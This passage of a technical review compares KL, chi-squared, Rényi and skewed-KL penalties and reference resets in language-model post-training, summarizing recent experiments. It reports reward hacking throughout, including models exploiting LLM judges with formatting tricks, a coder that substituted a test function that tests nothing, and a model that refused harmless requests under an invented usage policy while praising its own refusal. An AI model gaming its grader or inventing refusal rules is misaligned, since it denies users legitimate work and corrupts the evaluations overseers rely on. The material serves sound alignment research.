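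Huang and colleagues make a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The KL optimum ties each response's reward to β times the log of its probability ratio, so DPO treats that quantity as the reward and adjusts the model until the preferred responses score higher. Huang and colleagues replace the log of the ratio with the ratio plus its log, which corresponds to penalizing half the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence together. They keep the KL part because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to zero, and the method can't recover a response's reward from a ratio of zero.

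If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). With the combined penalty, the largest multiple is on the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these multiples are about 485 million and 21, respectively. In the worked example, the combined penalty would raise the flawed response's probability to about 0.9%.

They compared the two methods on summarization, starting from a model with a billion parameters and training three times with each setting. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

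| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared and KL | DPO (KL only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. The combined penalty does better when the developer trains for too long or sets β too low, where DPO's results collapse. But because it adds a second penalty at the same β, it is also stronger overall, and its models stayed closer to the reference model. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. Huang and colleagues' method does suffer much less than DPO from a badly chosen β, although four passes at β = 0.05 still made its results worse.

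### Rényi penalties

The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL. For an order α above 1, it is

log E₀[(π/π₀)^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting this divergence instead of KL. Under such a limit, the best trained model never gives responses below some reward threshold, and it multiplies the probability of each remaining response by a power of its excess reward, the amount by which its reward exceeds the threshold. With α = 2, the multiple is proportional to the excess. If the limit is 1 in the worked example, the probability of the flawed response can reach 4% under the Rényi divergence of order 2, compared with 22% under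 KL.

They prove that a fixed Rényi limit also limits the gain in reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem covers tails that shrink at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. That excludes the 1/t³ tail in the earlier table, but a standard inequality for α = 2 covers any reward with a finite variance, including this one. If the divergence is D, the gain is at most the reward's standard deviation times √(e^D − 1). For the 1/t³ tail, a divergence of 0.15 allows a gain of at most 0.35, whereas a KL of 0.15 allowed a gain of at least 10. Limiting the gain in reward rules out unlimited gains from errors in the reward, though it doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

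The experiments subtract β times the divergence from the reward instead of limiting the divergence, and this changes the incentive. The penalty for making a response certain is β · log(1/p) for every order, the same as with KL. In the worked example with α = 2 and β = 1, the score has a small peak where the flawed response has a probability of 0.6%. Beyond that, the score falls and then rises again, and it is highest when the model always gives the flawed response. Training that starts at the reference model would probably stop at the small peak, much as an agent with a lump-sum penalty can stop at its cautious optimum. A large enough jump during training could carry the model past the low point, after which the penalty would no longer stop the flawed response from becoming more likely.

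Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a small reward model and checked the results with a stronger one. They set β to 1 and tried every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10. Ordinary scores appeared light-tailed, so they made the tails heavier by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores much larger.

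With the KL penalty and heavy tails, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept climbing. With orders from 2 to 10, those scores typically rose and then leveled off.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues produced the heavy tails by training a model to find token sequences, including meaningless ones, that fooled an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They tested a KL penalty and Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, with eight attempts at each of 5,000 prompts. Scores from a separate reward model again rose and then fell under KL, but rose and flattened out under both Rényi penalties. The Rényi penalties also led to fewer extreme values in the training rewards, especially at order 4.

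Both experiments kept β at 1 for every order. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison. A fairer test would tune β separately for each order. The checks also used other reward models rather than people.

Zhang and colleagues show that best-of-n selection offers similar protection. The reference model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without further training. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. With 16 responses, the flawed response in the worked example would appear 1.6% of the time, but with 1,000 it would appear 63% of the time.

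### Judges with bounded scores

Reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the developer wanted, doesn't require a heavy tail. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models using scores from other language models that acted as judges. The scores ran from 0 to 9, so no error could be larger than 9. The judges had learned to imitate the judgments of a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which also evaluated the finished models.

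Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. With the judges that didn't reason, every trained model eventually exploited its judge. Most got the maximum score of 9 from their judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

This is consistent with the KL penalty for making a rare behavior common, which grows only logarithmically with the behavior's rarity. A bounded reward keeps E₀[e^(r/β)] finite, so an optimum exists, but the optimal policy can still consist mostly of an exploit. A strong enough penalty would keep any model close to its starting point, but it would also limit the improvements the developer wanted.

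Models trained with reasoning judges also scored well with gpt-oss-120b, but one of them had learned to fool both its training judge and gpt-oss-120b. This model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused harmless requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. When a user asked for an essay on habits for success, it replied that the platform did not allow it to write text. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default because they had seen no improvement from one, so the result doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented this strategy.

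## KL penalties and unfamiliar but correct answers

A KL penalty discourages every response that the reference model rarely gives, including correct ones. When a developer uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, the best solutions may be ones that the reference model almost never writes, so the penalty can limit the improvement.

### The charge on each word

A language model chooses one word, or part of a word, at a time. At a given point in a response, let q be the reference model's probability for some word and p the trained model's. As with whole responses, raising p by a tiny amount h increases the KL divergence by h times

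log(p/q) + 1.

This marginal penalty has no upper limit. Suppose a model would solve more math problems if it wrote "Wait" and checked its work, but the reference model writes "Wait" at that point only once in a million times. By the time training has raised the probability to 10%, the ratio of the two models' probabilities is 100,000 and the marginal penalty is 12.5. If the reference model's probability were a thousand times lower, the marginal penalty would be 19.4.

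The penalties on individual words add up over a response. If a new style of reasoning makes each of its 500 words 22% more likely than before, the log ratios add up to about 100. If β = 0.04 and a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty for always reasoning this way is 4 points, which is more than the reward.

If β is small enough, training can make a correct answer likely even if it was quite rare before. When correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). The table shows how often a model at this optimum would be right.

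| β | Reference model is right 1% of the time | Reference model is right once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | practically 100% | over 99.99% |

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model makes mistakes, an ordinary KL penalty always keeps even the best trained model below 100% accuracy. It proposes a penalty that compares the trained and reference models only on their correct answers. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra 8% of the time and by geometry 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. A trained model that uses algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20% would incur no penalty, because it keeps the same four-to-one ratio. The penalty requires a reliable way to tell which answers are correct.

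### Why some developers drop the penalty

Many developers train reasoning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but practice now varies. DeepSeek's own model report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), found that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

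*Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how long to reason, sets β to zero so that the model can explore answering quickly and stopping its reasoning early, which its base model rarely does. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the reference model didn't fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

Whether dropping the penalty helps depends on how easily the model can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems. In one version, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one, while in the other a language model judged the answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

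| Grader and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. The larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve problems when trained with the judge and no penalty. Models trained this way had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags.

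Some of the harm developers attribute to KL penalties may come from how the penalties are programmed. Training software estimates the divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one common method pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction. In an experiment that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with β = 0.1, this method did worse than every version without the error.

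Dropping the penalty can also make training unstable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch and found that GRPO without a KL penalty got worse over time when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty in those experiments kept the model close to a recent copy of itself, so it could stabilize training without tying the model to its starting point.

### A capped charge for raising probabilities

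*CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model loses when training omits the KL penalty, and proposed a compromise. The study trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on factual questions as well. The MATH score is the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and SelfAware tests whether it identifies questions that have no known answer. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. All the trained models in the table used GRPO.

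| Model and penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.372 | 0.102 |
| 3B, no penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| 3B, KL | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.125 |
| 3B, skewed KL | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.355 | 0.132 |
| 7B, before training | 0.498 | 0.564 | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| 7B, no penalty | 0.724 | 0.412 | 0.353 | 0.145 |
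| 7B, KL | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.491 | 0.095 |
| 7B, skewed KL | 0.699 | 0.557 | 0.495 | 0.086 |

Without a KL penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on MATH but lost 14 on TruthfulQA, and its calibration error doubled. The penalty prevented most of this damage but halved the gain on MATH.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to a reward that depends only on the final answer but applies equally to every word. Training reinforces the flaws in an argument that happens to reach the right answer, and it weakens the sound steps in a mostly sound argument that ends in a mistake. The smaller model's TruthfulQA score fell to 0.379 when they trained it without a penalty on only its above-average answers, and to 0.31 when they trained it on only its below-average answers.

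Their alternative, the skewed KL, compares the trained model with a mixture of itself and the reference model. The trained model makes up a share a of the mixture. If r is the ratio p/q, the marginal charge on a word becomes

log[r/(a·r + 1 − a)] + 1 − a·r/(a·r + 1 − a).

As r grows, this charge approaches log(1/a) and never exceeds it. Li and colleagues used a = 0.8, for which the cap is 0.223.

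| Ratio of new to reference probability | Charge with ordinary KL | Charge with skewed KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −5.91 | −4.31 |
| 0.1 | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 7.91 | 0.223 |

Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one word's probability lowers others, and only the differences between charges affect training. When the ratio rises from 1 to 1,000, the ordinary charge rises by 6.91 and the skewed charge by only 0.023. The skewed penalty therefore does almost nothing to stop training from making a rare word common. But as a word's probability falls toward zero, both charges fall without limit, so both penalties increasingly resist lowering it further.

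With the skewed KL, the smaller model kept nearly all of its gain on MATH and most of the protection on the other tests. The results were similar with two other training algorithms. Raising a from 0 (ordinary KL) to 0.4 and then 0.8 improved the MATH score from 0.51 to 0.56 and then 0.60, while the TruthfulQA score fell from 0.480 to 0.465. At a = 0.9, both scores were slightly lower than at 0.8.

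However, the skewed KL is also a weaker penalty. It is at most 1 − a times the ordinary KL (a fifth of it when a = 0.8). Li and colleagues used β = 0.04 for both penalties. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.008 or less might have worked as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape of the penalty made the difference.

The ordinary KL penalty has no upper limit, but that may not fully explain its effect on MATH either. Correct answers earned 1 and incorrect answers −1, so at β = 0.04 the KL optimum would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^50. Training can reinforce only answers the model produces, and few of those are so unlikely that they would still be uncommon after this increase. The penalty probably slowed the model's progress during its 700 training steps. GRPO may have added to the problem. When every answer in a group is correct, none scores above the group's average,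 so the reward has no effect on that question and only the penalty still acts on the model.

The skewed KL also weakens protection against reward errors because it caps the total penalty at any one word at β · log(1/a). Suppose the earlier flawed response, which the reference model gives once in 1,000 times, differs from other responses by a single word. If β is 1 and the reward model overrates the flawed response by only 0.3, the best model under the ordinary KL penalty gives it 0.13% of the time. Under the skewed KL with a = 0.8, the best model gives it about 83% of the time. Li and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, so their experiments didn't test this risk.

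### Too strict and too lax

The same KL penalty can block a useful kind of reasoning and permit an extreme exploit, because the penalty depends on both how unfamiliar a response is and how often the model gives it. Suppose β is 0.04 and the reference model gives each of two responses with probability e^−30, or about once in ten trillion times. One is a correct solution worth 1 point, and the other is an exploit that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. All other responses score 0.

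| Change to the model | Gain in average reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct solution | 1 | 1.2 |
| Gives the exploit once in 1,000 times | 1 | 0.0009 |

The penalty outweighs the gain from the correct solution but is negligible for the exploit, because each response's log ratio is weighted by the probability that the model gives that response. Even if the model always gave the exploit, the penalty would be only 1.2, against a reward of 1,000. Lowering β to allow the correct solution would reduce the penalty for the exploit even further.

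### A small weight that removed an exploit

When rewards are bounded, a small penalty can sometimes stop an exploit without losing much accuracy. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader ran a test function, but the model could supply its own version, and one that tested nothing earned the same 3 points as a correct solution.

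They compared an ordinary KL penalty with one they call persona-preserving regularization. During training, the model's instructions described it as an expert programmer. The new penalty instead compares the trained and original models' answers without those instructions, so the model is freer to change its behavior under the training instructions. The table shows results averaged over three training runs, with a weight of 0.05 for both penalties.

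| Penalty | Correct, training instructions | Exploits, training instructions | Correct, told not to cheat | Exploits, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| None | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL | 40.7% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| KL without instructions | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.9% | 0% |

Both penalties nearly eliminated the exploit, but the ordinary one also prevented most of the improvement. The differences in accuracy are uncertain because the results varied by several points between runs.

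Zhao and colleagues then tried weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1 for the new penalty. Even at 0.01, the exploit rate was at most 0.7%, except when the instructions explicitly encouraged cheating, when it was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. They didn't vary the weight of the ordinary penalty in this ablation, so that penalty might also have reduced accuracy less at a smaller weight.

The KL optimum doesn't explain why such small weights work. With an ordinary penalty weighted at 0.05, the odds of an exploit worth 3 points, relative to a wrong answer, could grow by a factor of e^60. GRPO rescales rewards, so the exact figure doesn't apply, but the exploit's reward would almost certainly still have outweighed the penalty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their penalty made the model try the exploit less often, so training had fewer chances to reinforce it. If so, the protection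 might not last through a training run much longer than their 200 updates.

### Resetting the reference model

A developer can also keep a strong penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current model. Each round then allows only a small change, but the changes accumulate. If training reaches the optimum in every round, i rounds with weight β produce the same model as one round with weight β/i. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 would raise a model's accuracy from 1% to 99.6%, as would a single round at β = 0.1.

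Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* why the two approaches can differ in practice. A penalty toward a fixed reference model must be weak for the model to improve much. Training then tends to reinforce whichever good answers are already common, and these can crowd out a better but less common one. In their example, the original model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. That answer's probability then falls almost to zero while average reward keeps rising, and the fixed penalty pulls back strongly only after that. Recovery can take exponentially many steps, even without sampling noise.

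With resets, each round can use a strong penalty that prevents such a collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough to its optimum, then for most questions the model always gives the best answers at least half as often as the original model did. Their full guarantees on training time cover simplified models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. The researchers list DeepSeek's training procedures, ProRL, and Kimi K1.5 and K2 among the methods that use resets.

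Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarization. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, both to label the training data for a smaller reward model and to score the results. The table shows how often the large model scored each model's summaries above the reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
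| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also tried many fixed weights for the smaller Pythia model, and none matched the resets. They credit the resets' advantage to the later part of each round. After the reward levels off, training moves toward models whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, and the smaller reward model was more accurate on those models' summaries. But on a broader set of instructions, resets beat a fixed reference at only one of three model sizes, and only by half a point.

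Resets also remove the limit on how far the model can eventually move from its starting point. In the earlier example, where a flawed response mistakenly gets a reward of 10, a KL penalty with β = 5 keeps the probability of that response at 0.7%. After five rounds at the same β, each trained to its optimum, the probability would be 96%.
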